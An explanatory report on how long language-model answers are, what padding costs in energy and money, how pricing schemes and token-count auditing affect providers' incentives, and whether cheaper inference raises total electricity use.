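For example, the shortest answer to a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", which is one character. A 147-character answer that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a remark about impurities scores 146 because it is 146 characters longer.

| Model | Unclear message | Factual question | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
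| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The median overall score among the 76 models and settings tested was about 274 characters, or perhaps 70 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models tested, gave the shortest answers. Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but release date explains only about 4 per cent of the variation among the 57 with known dates (a correlation of 0.21). The low scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that capable models need not be wordy, and that developers' training choices matter more than a model's age.

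Borisov and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and they ran the models through a programming interface, without the instructions that a chat product adds. The larger omission for energy is that YapBench counts only the text the user sees. In one of their examples, a reasoning model given the prompt "1" wrote several hundred words of reasoning about what the user might want, but YapBench scores only its reply, which was two short sentences asking how it could help.

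### Ways to shorten answers

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, ran 12 language models on five sets of mostly factual questions, then sorted the text of 500 answers by purpose. Only about 42 per cent of the text was the answer itself. Helpful extra information made up 21 per cent, irrelevant text 18 per cent, explanations 11.5 per cent and pleasantries 5 per cent. Much of the irrelevant text came from small models that kept writing after finishing the answer, which a well-tuned commercial service should avoid.

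Adding "Answer briefly" to the prompt shortened answers by about 38 per cent on average. Asking for only the minimal answer shortened them by about 60 per cent and cut energy use by about 28 per cent. Across the prompts that worked well, the saving was 25 to 60 per cent. Giving the model ten example answers to copy saved nothing, because the model had to read much more and did not reliably write less.

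Quality seemed to improve, but Poddar and colleagues measured it by overlap with short reference answers, which favours short text. They also found that the instructions removed useful explanations. They recommend short answers by default, with detail on request, which suits factual questions much better than advice or teaching.

Some users drop articles, prepositions and similar words from their prompts to save tokens. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested this on eight models and five benchmarks. It saved about 15 tokens per prompt on the four commercial models, but three of them then wrote 10 to 18 more tokens per answer, which raised the cost by 3 to 15 per cent, and accuracy fell. Energy use almost certainly rose as well, since writing a token takes more energy than reading one.

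Asking for terse answers worked better, cutting the cost by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 on three of the commercial models. Accuracy on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests mostly held steady. GPT-5.4 was the exception because most of its billed output is hidden reasoning, which the instruction did not shorten.

Singhal and colleagues tried to correct the reward model by balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the Stack dataset, this cut the average answer from 257 to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred the new answers 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance, at 53 per cent accuracy. On RLCD, the scores still followed length after balancing. No single fix worked on all three datasets.

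Huang and colleagues (2024) instead adjusted the scores of finished reward models to remove the part that length could predict. According to the DatologyAI study, this raised the average result of 33 models by about 3 points on RewardBench, a standard test. Correcting a reward model for length therefore doesn't have to lower its quality, but success depends on the training data containing something better than length for the model to learn from.

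**Limiting the reasoning.** Providers let customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. On one OpenAI model, moving from medium to high effort multiplies output by about 1.6. Developers can also add a length penalty during training. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 minus a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer scores 0. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.9 if it is 1,000 tokens long and 0.5 if it is 5,000.

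*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that this simple penalty often lowers performance. One reason is that it reduces the reward most for correct answers to hard problems, which need the longest reasoning. Other experiments had more encouraging results. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), a more flexible length reward shortened the reasoning and made backtracking rarer, while checking and planning held steady. *REA-RL* (2025) reports that a length reward alone sharply reduced self-checking on easy problems but not on hard ones, where the model needed it to earn the reward.

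DatologyAI trained small models that answer questions about images on data selected for correct, concise answers. Its 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per answer, against 1,284 for a Qwen model of similar size that reasons at length. The Qwen model was slightly more accurate, at 70.4 per cent against 69.1 per cent, but needed 35 times as much computation per correct answer. The exact ratio deserves some caution because DatologyAI sells data selection and calculated the computation from token counts instead of measuring energy.

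The same study most clearly separates padding from useful reasoning. Across eight groups of skills, it compared concise models with wordy models that did not reason and with models that reasoned step by step. The wordy models were no more accurate than the concise ones in any group. The reasoning models beat the concise ones in four of the eight groups at 2 billion parameters, but in only one at 4 billion. The reasoning model still solved some problems that the concise one missed, so concise training did not entirely replace reasoning.

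A developer can identify padding by removing text and checking whether answers stay as accurate and users as well informed. If accuracy falls, the removed text was useful, and whether it was worth the energy depends on how much a correct answer matters.

### What halving an answer saves

If energy use rises in proportion to the tokens a model writes, a provider that cuts a 600-token answer to 300 tokens by removing padding halves the energy the answer uses. Oviedo and colleagues' median for a 300-token answer is 0.31 Wh, so the cut would save 0.31 Wh of 0.62 Wh.

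For short prompts on a busy server, it is reasonable to assume that energy use falls in proportion to answer length, but measurements by Poddar and colleagues show that this can overstate the saving. Cutting length by 60 per cent saved only 28 per cent of the energy. At that rate, halving an answer would save about 23 per cent. They tested small models outside a commercial service, so 23 per cent is better used as a cautious figure than as a forecast.

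Hidden reasoning makes the percentage saving even smaller. If the model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens before the visible answer, the total falls only from 3,600 tokens to 3,300.

| Case | Before | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy proportional to tokens written | 0.62 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 50% |
| Energy falls as in Poddar and colleagues' tests | 0.62 Wh | 0.48 Wh | 23% |
| Proportional, with 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens | 3.7 Wh | 3.4 Wh | 8% |

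Asking a reasoning model for a brief reply saves little electricity unless the reasoning gets shorter too. On an easy question, lowering the effort setting usually saves far more than shortening the visible answer.

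## Who pays for a long answer

A longer answer always uses more electricity and chip time, and whether the provider recovers the cost depends on how it charges. Customers pay by the token, through a flat monthly fee, or not at all, in which case the provider relies on advertisers or investors.

### What length earns

Let n be the number of tokens a model writes, p the price per token and c the provider's cost per token, most of which is chip time. A server with eight H100s that writes 2,300 tokens a second produces 8.3 million an hour. At a rent of $22.56 an hour, that comes to $2.72 per million tokens. The example below rounds this up to $3 to allow for electricity and other costs, and uses GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million. The flat plan costs $20 a month, and its subscriber asks 900 questions a month. The free service earns 0.4 cents per message from advertising. The sums leave out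 the cost of reading prompts.

| Way of charging | What the provider keeps | 300-token answer | 600-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the token | n(p − c) | 0.21 cents | 0.42 cents |
| Flat fee, with F as the fee's share per answer | F − nc | 2.13 cents | 2.04 cents |
| Free, with A as advertising revenue per answer | A − nc | 0.31 cents | 0.22 cents |

A provider that charges by the token doubles its profit by doubling the length of its answers, as long as customers stay. It earns less than before only if it loses more than half of its requests. If it pads its answers by 10 per cent, losing about 9 per cent of its requests cancels the gain.

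On the flat plan, each extra token raises the provider's costs but not its revenue. In ordinary chat, the subscriber's 900 answers of 600 tokens cost the provider only $1.62 a month. A subscriber whose agent writes 10 million tokens a month costs the provider $30 and pays $20.

The free service also loses money when answers are longer, but it gains from every extra message. Two 300-token answers earn it 0.62 cents, compared with 0.22 cents for one 600-token answer. It earns the most from short answers that make the user ask again. In March 2026 OpenAI changed a ChatGPT model to cut "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of answers, such as "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company began showing advertisements to some users that year and says that advertising does not affect the answers. Long answers can still be profitable on a free or flat-rate service if people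 like them enough to come back.

Most subscriptions also have usage limits. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics explains that a provider cannot see how much each task is worth to a subscriber, so it sells token budgets of several sizes and people reveal their demand by the plan they choose. A wordy model uses up these budgets faster, so subscribers upgrade or buy extra credits sooner. A limited subscription therefore gives the provider a weaker version of the incentive it has under per-token pricing.

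### Who chooses the length

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) models a customer who decides how many tokens to spend on each task. Each extra token improves the result by less than the one before. The efficient length is reached when one more token is worth exactly what it costs to produce. A customer who pays more than that cost for each token stops a little short of the efficient length.

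In practice the provider controls much of the length through training, default settings and instructions that the customer never sees. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, analyse what a profit-seeking provider does with that control. In their example, two providers compete to answer a set of questions, and a customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. Both charge 25 per cent more than their costs. The first provider can let its model reason a little or a lot:

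| First provider's setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Provider's profit | Value to the customer after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $0.06 | $1.09 |
| Much reasoning | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 |

The second provider's best offer leaves the customer with only 38 cents of value, so the customer picks the first provider whichever setting it uses. The first provider therefore chooses the costly setting, which earns it 19 cents more and leaves the customer 54 cents worse off. The added reasoning improves the answers, but it costs 75 cents and is worth only 40 cents to the customer.

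The result depends on weak competition. If the second provider offered more than 55 cents of value, the first would have to return to the cheaper setting to keep the customer. In experiments with open models on mathematics, science and open-ended questions, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that charging for computation made the market up to 19 per cent less efficient than it could be. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The customer's payment would depend on how much more value the winner offers than the runner-up.

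### Billing for tokens the model did not write

A provider can also overcharge without making the answer any longer. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. Suppose a model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The customer sees only the text, so they can't check the count.

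Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider that halves its advertised price and doubles its reported token counts earns the same per answer as an honest rival and attracts customers who compare advertised prices.

One remedy is to make providers publish the probability that the model gave to each token, so that an unlikely split of the text into tokens stands out. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally hard. But with a simple shortcut, a provider could still overcharge by up to 11.2 per cent on a small Llama model when the settings let it pick very unlikely tokens. Under stricter settings, the overcharge fell to 0.28 per cent.

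*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* recommends charging by the character. It proves that this is the only way to remove the incentive to overcharge if every character costs the same and the bill is a sum over tokens. A provider can keep its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and four characters to a token, the new price is $2.50 per million characters. Charging by the character would also be partly fairer to people who write in languages other than English, whose text tends to split into more tokens, according to the paper's plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

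Charging by the character removes the provider's gain from reporting false token counts. But the provider still earns more from a longer text, and customers cannot count the characters in hidden reasoning. This pricing also gives the provider a reason to express the same text in fewer tokens, which would save some energy.

An independent auditor can detect false token counts without access to the provider's systems. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test in which the auditor sends a provider one query after another and compares each reported count with an estimate of how many tokens the model normally uses for the same text. The evidence accumulates with each answer. In experiments with open models, the test detected dishonest reporting after fewer than about 70 answers and wrongly flagged honest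 providers less than 5 per cent of the time.

### Making the model write more

That test cannot catch a provider that secretly makes its model write more, because the reported count is then correct. The longer answer also uses chip time for every added token, whereas a false count uses almost no electricity.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, showed that a dishonest provider could make four open models write more than ten times as much while losing an average of only 1.88 percentage points of accuracy. They also designed an audit for customers, in which the auditor asks a question once as normal and once with a change that encourages a longer answer. An honest service writes much more the second time, while a service that already inflates its answers can't lengthen them much further.

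Chen and colleagues applied the audit to 15 commercial services in 2026 and flagged seven. In tests on open models, it wrongly flagged honest services less than 2 per cent of the time, so seven is far more than false flags would produce if live services behave like the test models. But the result doesn't establish a motive. They count any undisclosed change that lengthens the billed output, including one that a provider makes to improve its answers. The audit might also flag a model that became very wordy in training.

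An audit of gateways, companies that resell access to other firms' models, found that some substituted one model for another without telling customers and that bills were off by as much as 62.8 per cent. Customers of resellers have more reason to check their bills and the model they receive than those who buy directly from a well-known developer, which risks its reputation if it is caught doing the same.

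### What companies have changed

Companies' announcements are the best public record of how they set answer length, although they are not neutral sources. The table draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, its model release notes and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026. Go is ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, and Plus and Pro cost more.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
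|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 switches by itself between quick answers and reasoning | Quality: a simpler product |
| December 2025 | OpenAI ends this switching for Free and Go users | Choice |
| January and February 2026 | OpenAI shortens ChatGPT's standard thinking time | Speed |
| March 2026 | OpenAI moves paying users who reach a reasoning limit to a smaller model | Capacity: continued access during heavy use |
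| March 2026 | Anthropic lowers Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium | Speed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restores high effort | Quality |
| April 2026 | Anthropic caps the length of Claude Code's messages, then removes the cap | Less verbosity, then quality |
| May 2026 | OpenAI makes overly long answers rarer in GPT-5.5 Instant | Quality |
| August 2026 | OpenAI gives Free and Go users unlimited text chats | None |
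| September 2026 | OpenAI ends automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users | None |

None of these announcements gives the company's own costs as the reason. But speed is hard to separate from cost, because a model that reasons less also uses less chip time.

**Automatic routing.** A router is software that sends each prompt to a cheaper or a costlier model. The router OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 almost certainly raised the company's costs, because it increased the use of reasoning models. Sam Altman said that their use rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reported that some users had suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer expensive requests towards cheap models, and that the company at first sharply reduced paying users' reasoning quotas. OpenAI later raised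 the limit to 3,000 reasoning messages a week.

OpenAI said it removed the router, which automatically switched Free and Go users to a reasoning model, because those users preferred ordinary chat. It left them a button for reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. Both explanations fit the facts, since OpenAI pays for every automatic switch on a free or flat plan, and ending the switches saves chip time whether or not users wanted the change.

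Since June 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro users have been able to choose between settings such as Instant, Medium and High, and OpenAI also lets users adjust the style of answers. Most people leave such settings alone. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium, it added notices telling users they could change it, but most kept medium. The company's default therefore determines how much reasoning most customers get.

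Anthropic made that change because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had found slightly weaker results and much shorter delays at medium effort. It reversed the change about a month later, after users said they preferred better results by default. Fortune (2026) reported the complaints, including accusations that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic denied ever degrading its models on purpose. Lower effort also made subscribers' usage limits last longer, so it would have helped with a shortage even if that was not the motive.

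Anthropic removed its length cap sooner, after four days. It had found that Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy, which helped the model on hard problems but used more tokens, so it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had seen no harm in several weeks of internal tests, but performance dropped by 3 per cent on one evaluation in a broader set. A length cap can therefore cut text that the model was using to do its work, even if ordinary tests detect no harm.

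Usage limits protect the provider from its heaviest users, but subscribers also reach them sooner when the provider's service runs inefficiently. In March 2026 a bug in Claude Code kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, so the servers had to reprocess text they would otherwise have reused from the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers reached their limits faster than expected, and it reset the limits for everyone. In late 2025 OpenAI's coding tool began suggesting a smaller, cheaper model to users who had reached 90 per cent of their five-hour allowance, so that they could keep working.

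### From flat fees to metering

Agents have made flat fees harder to sustain. *AI工具告別訂閱制 轉向按量付費考驗企業成本掌控* (商傳媒, 2026), from a Taiwanese business news outlet, reports that the heaviest users of some AI services cost far more to serve than they pay each month. It describes a move to charging by use because of these costs, often through a basic subscription with extra fees. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) also attributes this trend to cost and links it to the rapid growth in token use.

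According to Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026), Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business licences bought through its partners from 1 December 2026. The subscription for the office assistant remains, but Microsoft meters advanced agent work separately.

OpenAI has kept limits on agent use while making text chats unlimited for people who pay little or nothing. It has sold extra credits for its coding tool since October 2025, and in September 2026 it announced a $500 plan with more agent use and a smaller allowance on its $200 plan. A month later it cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowance on its $100 and $500 plans. The different treatment of chat and agents reflects the costs in the example at the start of this section, where a month of ordinary chat costs the provider a dollar or two,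 while an agent can use up a subscription fee several times over.

Metering gives providers a stronger reason to let models write more, and it applies most to agents, which already write the longest outputs. It also gives customers a bill they can check.

### Has any company padded answers for revenue?

There is no public evidence that a major AI company has made its answers longer to earn more. The closest thing to it is the seven services that Chen and colleagues flagged, but the audit cannot show why those services' output was long.

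Some company decisions are evidence against this. When OpenAI made overly long answers less common in May 2026, it changed the model for developers, who pay by the token, as well as for ChatGPT users. It therefore earned less from each answer to developers that became shorter, unless they responded by buying more.

Anthropic's length cap is more ambiguous. It applied to Claude Code and two related products, but not to the direct access that developers buy by the token. This fits the incentives, since many Claude Code users pay a flat fee. But the reason may simply be that Anthropic writes the instructions for its own products and developers write the instructions for theirs.

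In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to "improve the length" of answers, because automated monitoring had flagged more of the model's content. OpenAI did not say whether it had wanted longer or shorter answers. Companies evidently change answer length as an ordinary part of developing a model, and outsiders rarely learn why.

This evidence is incomplete because companies do not publish their internal tests comparing revenue from longer and shorter answers, if they run any. A company could also profit from padding without planning to, by giving low priority to fixing a length bias that came from training.

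Besides billing, developers have another motive for long answers, which is to raise benchmark scores. *The Harness Effect* (2026) defines "token maxing" as a series of releases in which each improvement in quality takes more tokens than the system's record so far would suggest. Suppose one version of an agent scores 0.80 on a quality benchmark using 20,000 tokens per task, and the next scores 0.84 using 40,000. The second version completes only 21 tasks per million tokens, down from 40. A team whose managers judge it by benchmark scores will release the second version, and the customer pays for the extra tokens.

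### What holds length back

Competition on the cost of a finished task is one restraint on padded answers. Reviewers now publish the cost of running a model through a whole test as well as its price per token. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that in December 2025 one such test cost $1,294 with GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, $1,498 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro. A company that padded its answers would look worse in that comparison even if it cut its token price.

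Customers can also automate the comparison. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents a router for agents that chooses among eight models. The router estimates each model's chance of getting a step right, then picks the one with the lowest average cost per query among those likely to succeed. That cost is based on the number of tokens each model wrote in tests, so longer answers raise it. For example, a model priced at $2 per million tokens that writes 3,000 tokens costs 0.6 cents, while a $5 model that writes 800 costs 0.4 cents. The router got 78.3 per cent of answers right, against 75.6 per cent for the best single model, and cost 59 per cent less.

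It is less clear how many customers look this closely. 商傳媒 reports that large companies have set monthly spending caps, monitored staff use and switched to cheaper or open models. It also cites surveys in which many companies did not know accurately what they were spending. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed a dozen business teams and found that the teams tended to default to large, popular models and overspend. Careful buyers limit padding mainly on the accounts with the largest bills.

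Long answers are also slow. At 50 tokens a second, 300 tokens of padding add six seconds, and an agent that adds that much padding to each of 100 steps finishes ten minutes later. Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave speed as a reason for reducing their models' reasoning in early 2026, which suggests that users notice delays sooner than the cost.

The strongest restraint on padding in 2026 is probably the shortage of chips. A fully loaded server generates 8.3 million tokens an hour however long the answers are, which brings in $83 at $10 per million. If every answer grows from 300 to 600 tokens, the server finishes 13,800 answers an hour instead of 27,600 for the same revenue, and the provider turns away customers who may then stay with a rival. Padding raises revenue only when chips would otherwise sit idle, and then it is very profitable because the extra tokens cost the provider little more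 than the electricity.

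## Does cheaper inference raise total electricity use?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that more efficient steam engines had not reduced Britain's use of coal. They made steam power cheaper, so the country used far more of it and burned more coal overall. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, describe two opposing effects. Better engines need less coal per unit of output, but the lower cost raises output. The rebound effect is the part of a saving that extra use cancels. When extra use cancels more than the whole saving, as it did with coal, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

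### When a saving backfires

Suppose an improvement cuts the energy used for an answer by a small percentage, g. If energy makes up a share s of the price and the provider passes the saving on, the price falls by s × g. Price elasticity, e, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent, so the number of answers rises by e × s × g. The change in total energy combines the two effects:

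change in total energy ≈ −g + (e × s × g) = −g × (1 − s × e)

The rebound is therefore about s × e, and total energy use rises only if s × e is more than 1.

The share s must include every cost that falls along with energy use. Software that lets a chip finish each answer in half the time halves the chip rent, building costs and electricity for that answer, so s is 1. More efficient cooling lowers only the electricity bill, which is about 4 per cent of the chip rent, so s is about 0.04.

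With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the energy per answer has opposite results in these two cases:

- The faster software halves the price. Use rises by a factor of 2^1.1, or 2.14, and each answer takes half the energy, so total energy rises by about 7 per cent.
- Halving only the electricity lowers the price by 2 per cent. Use rises by about 2.2 per cent, so total energy falls by about 49 per cent.

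In the second case, total energy would rise only if the elasticity were above 25, and no estimate comes close to that. A rebound large enough to matter therefore has to come from savings in chip time, which providers have the strongest reason to make.

The formula does not apply to a site that is short of power and has customers waiting, because its electricity use stays the same whatever the elasticity.

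### How strongly customers respond to price

The most careful estimate of how AI use responds to price comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied open models that several companies host at different prices on the OpenRouter marketplace. Comparing different models would be misleading, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Hosts of the same open model sell nearly the same product, so when one changes its price, the change in its traffic is more likely to be a response to the price.

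They used 32,539 daily observations and adjusted for each host's speed, delay and maximum text length. The elasticity was 0.55 when they allowed only for the date, and 1.08 when they also allowed for differences between models. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in demand for each model, was 1.11.

That figure is very close to the threshold of 1, and its standard error is 0.22, so the data fit an elasticity anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. If software halved all serving costs, total energy use would fall by about 20 per cent at the lower end of that range and rise by about 45 per cent at the upper end.

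The estimate also overstates how much total use grows, because some of a host's new traffic comes from its rivals. Suppose two hosts each serve 100 million tokens a day of the same model at the same price. One cuts its price by 10 per cent, and its traffic rises by 11 million tokens, 9 million of which come from the other host. The first host's elasticity is 1.1, but total use has risen by only 1 per cent while the average price has fallen by about 5 per cent, so the elasticity for the two hosts together is about 0.2. OpenRouter's software adds to this shift by sending many requests to cheaper hosts without the customer choosing one.

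For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for the paradox in the short run. They call their estimates preliminary, and the abstract of the version that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026 does not mention the estimates.

A later study of the same marketplace, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), found a lower elasticity, about 0.7 for the typical model version. It tracked 261 versions of commercial and open models from February 2024 to May 2026 and compared each version's share of traffic with its price, allowing for its capability, speed and developer.

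Like the earlier estimate, this one counts customers who switch between models, so the elasticity of total use should be lower. But the estimate may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues could not find price changes that were unrelated to quality. If expensive models have strengths that benchmarks miss, customers will seem less sensitive to price than they are. An elasticity below 1 is also odd for a company that sets its own prices, since it could raise the price, earn more revenue and serve fewer tokens.

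*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes demand as inelastic overall. However, it reports that some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new tasks that total token use rose. The overall result deserves less weight because customers' willingness to pay for better models can hide how they respond to price.

Studies of cloud computing, an older market in which companies rent computers by the hour, have found a similar spread, though none of them measured AI inference. Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, when the market was young. More recent work found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of machines, and another study found about 0.5 where customers could choose between regular machines and cheaper spare capacity.

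| Market | Elasticity | Total energy if all serving costs halve |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts of the same open model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | +8% |
| Versions of AI models (Zhang and colleagues) | About 0.7 | −19% |
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | +15% |
| Rented computers, recent study | 0.63 to 0.94 | −23% to −4% |
| Regular and spare cloud machines | About 0.5 | −29% |

In all five rows, extra use cancels a large part of the saving. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, halving serving costs saves 29 per cent of the energy instead of 50 per cent.

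### What short-run estimates miss

Demirer and colleagues measured how traffic responded to day-to-day price differences. They acknowledge that price falls could raise use much more over several years than over several days. A company may need months to decide whether to use a language model, rebuild its software around one and train its staff.

New uses are the most obvious long-run effect. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper about cryptocurrencies that would run AI models as part of their security, assumes that the elasticity of inference is above 1 because lower prices make new uses possible. Demirer and colleagues' case studies of new models provide some evidence for this. When Google released the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, total traffic on OpenRouter grew along with the new model's, and other popular models lost little. When Anthropic released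 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable model, its traffic came almost entirely from its predecessor. These comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of each release, and other changes in those weeks could have affected traffic.

Agents are probably the largest new use. In Cho and colleagues' tests, one agent processed about 2.8 million tokens to work on one software bug. At $1 per million tokens, that costs about $2.80, which a software company may be willing to pay. At $30 per million it would cost $84, and far fewer companies would let an agent attempt routine bugs. An estimate based on small price differences between hosts cannot capture a use that appears only after prices have fallen a long way.

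Customers also use lower prices to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4's level of capability fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the average price customers paid stayed fairly stable in 2025, at about $1 per million tokens read and $2 to $4 per million tokens written. Over the same year, the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale that combines several benchmarks.

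Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern over a longer period. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the price of a given level of capability, speed and text length fell by 71 per cent a year, while the average price paid per token fell by only 17 per cent a year. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. The 71 per cent annual fall came almost entirely from new models that offered more for the same money.

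The measured price trend depends on the method. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Zhang and colleagues' figure is equivalent to a fall of about 3.4-fold a year. This slower figure is more useful for predicting demand because it gives more weight to the models that customers use most, whereas the cost of reaching a score can fall as soon as one cheap model matches it.

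*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance kept falling, but the cost of running benchmarks stayed the same or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Neither trend measures energy use. Prices can fall because profit margins shrink, and a customer who spends the savings on a larger model may use as much electricity as before.

Prices are also a poor guide to demand from the many people who use chatbots free or for a flat fee, because cheaper inference affects them only if the provider responds by loosening usage limits, speeding up answers or adding features. The estimates above come from developers who pay by the token and can easily switch models, and do not cover consumer chat.

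### Checking prompts against the totals

ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, the answers used 0.85 GWh a day, an average of about 35 MW. At that rate, they would use 0.31 TWh a year.

OpenAI had far more capacity than that. The company disclosed 1.9 GW of data-centre power at the end of 2025, according to clawdbytes (2026), a blog summarising an analysis by Epoch AI. At 71 per cent of capacity, the rate Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre, the equipment would draw about 1.35 GW on average, or 38 times as much as the prompts.

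Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips have the computing power of about 20 million H100s. If they need as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI does, they would require about 22 GW of capacity and use roughly 140 TWh a year. This rough figure is probably too high because newer chips do more work per watt.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) cites an IEA estimate that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, a little over 400 TWh, after their use had grown by 12 per cent a year for five years. This total covers all data centre services, including email and video streaming.

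| Load | Average power |
|---|---|
| 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day at 0.34 Wh | 35 MW |
| The same prompts at Garland and Heneghan's simulated mean of 0.80 Wh | 83 MW |
| The same prompts with a tenth needing long answers, as in Microsoft's simulation | 177 MW |
| OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, used at 71 per cent | 1,350 MW |
| All AI chips in 2026 (rough) | 16,000 MW |
| All data centres in 2024 | 47,000 MW |

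Even if every prompt used ten times 0.34 Wh, prompts would account for only about a quarter of OpenAI's estimated load. The total therefore cannot be used to confirm or refute the per-prompt figure, and a small per-prompt figure is a poor guide to the total.

Several other activities fill the gap. Nobody outside the company can say exactly how much each uses, but some can be put in proportion.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. The claim that inference uses up to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime energy probably leaves out most of this work, because failed experiments are not part of any model's lifetime.

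Hausfather's eight weeks of work with AI agents used an estimated 70 to 330 kWh. A million people working that way would use 50 to 250 MW on average, more than the 2.5 billion short prompts use. Some of this work runs on the same chips as chat, but the count of ChatGPT prompts leaves out most of it.

ChatGPT's prompt count does not include requests that developers and companies send to OpenAI's models through its API. A single business task, such as summarising thousands of documents, can process more text than a chatbot user does in a year.

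**Images and video.** The most energy-intensive video in Chung and colleagues' tests used as much as about 950 chat answers at 0.34 Wh.

**Spare capacity.** The calculation above already allows for this by assuming that 29 per cent of OpenAI's capacity went unused on average.

OpenAI's use probably also grew between July, the month of the prompt count, and the end of the year. Other companies also do much of the world's AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

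Google's total electricity use rose by 37 per cent in 2025, despite the 33-fold fall in energy per median Gemini prompt. That total also covers search, YouTube and cloud customers. The efficiency gain did not stop the growth, but it may not have caused it either.

### Efficiency, better models and investment

AI use can grow because prices fall, models become more capable, or companies spend heavily on promoting AI and building capacity. The OpenRouter data allow a rough estimate of how much of the growth comes from price.

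Zhang and colleagues report that weekly traffic on the marketplace grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. If prices fell 71 per cent a year, use would grow about 2.4-fold a year at a price elasticity of 0.7, and 3.9-fold at 1.1. The remaining factor of 9 to 15 a year must come from other causes unless the long-run elasticity is much higher.

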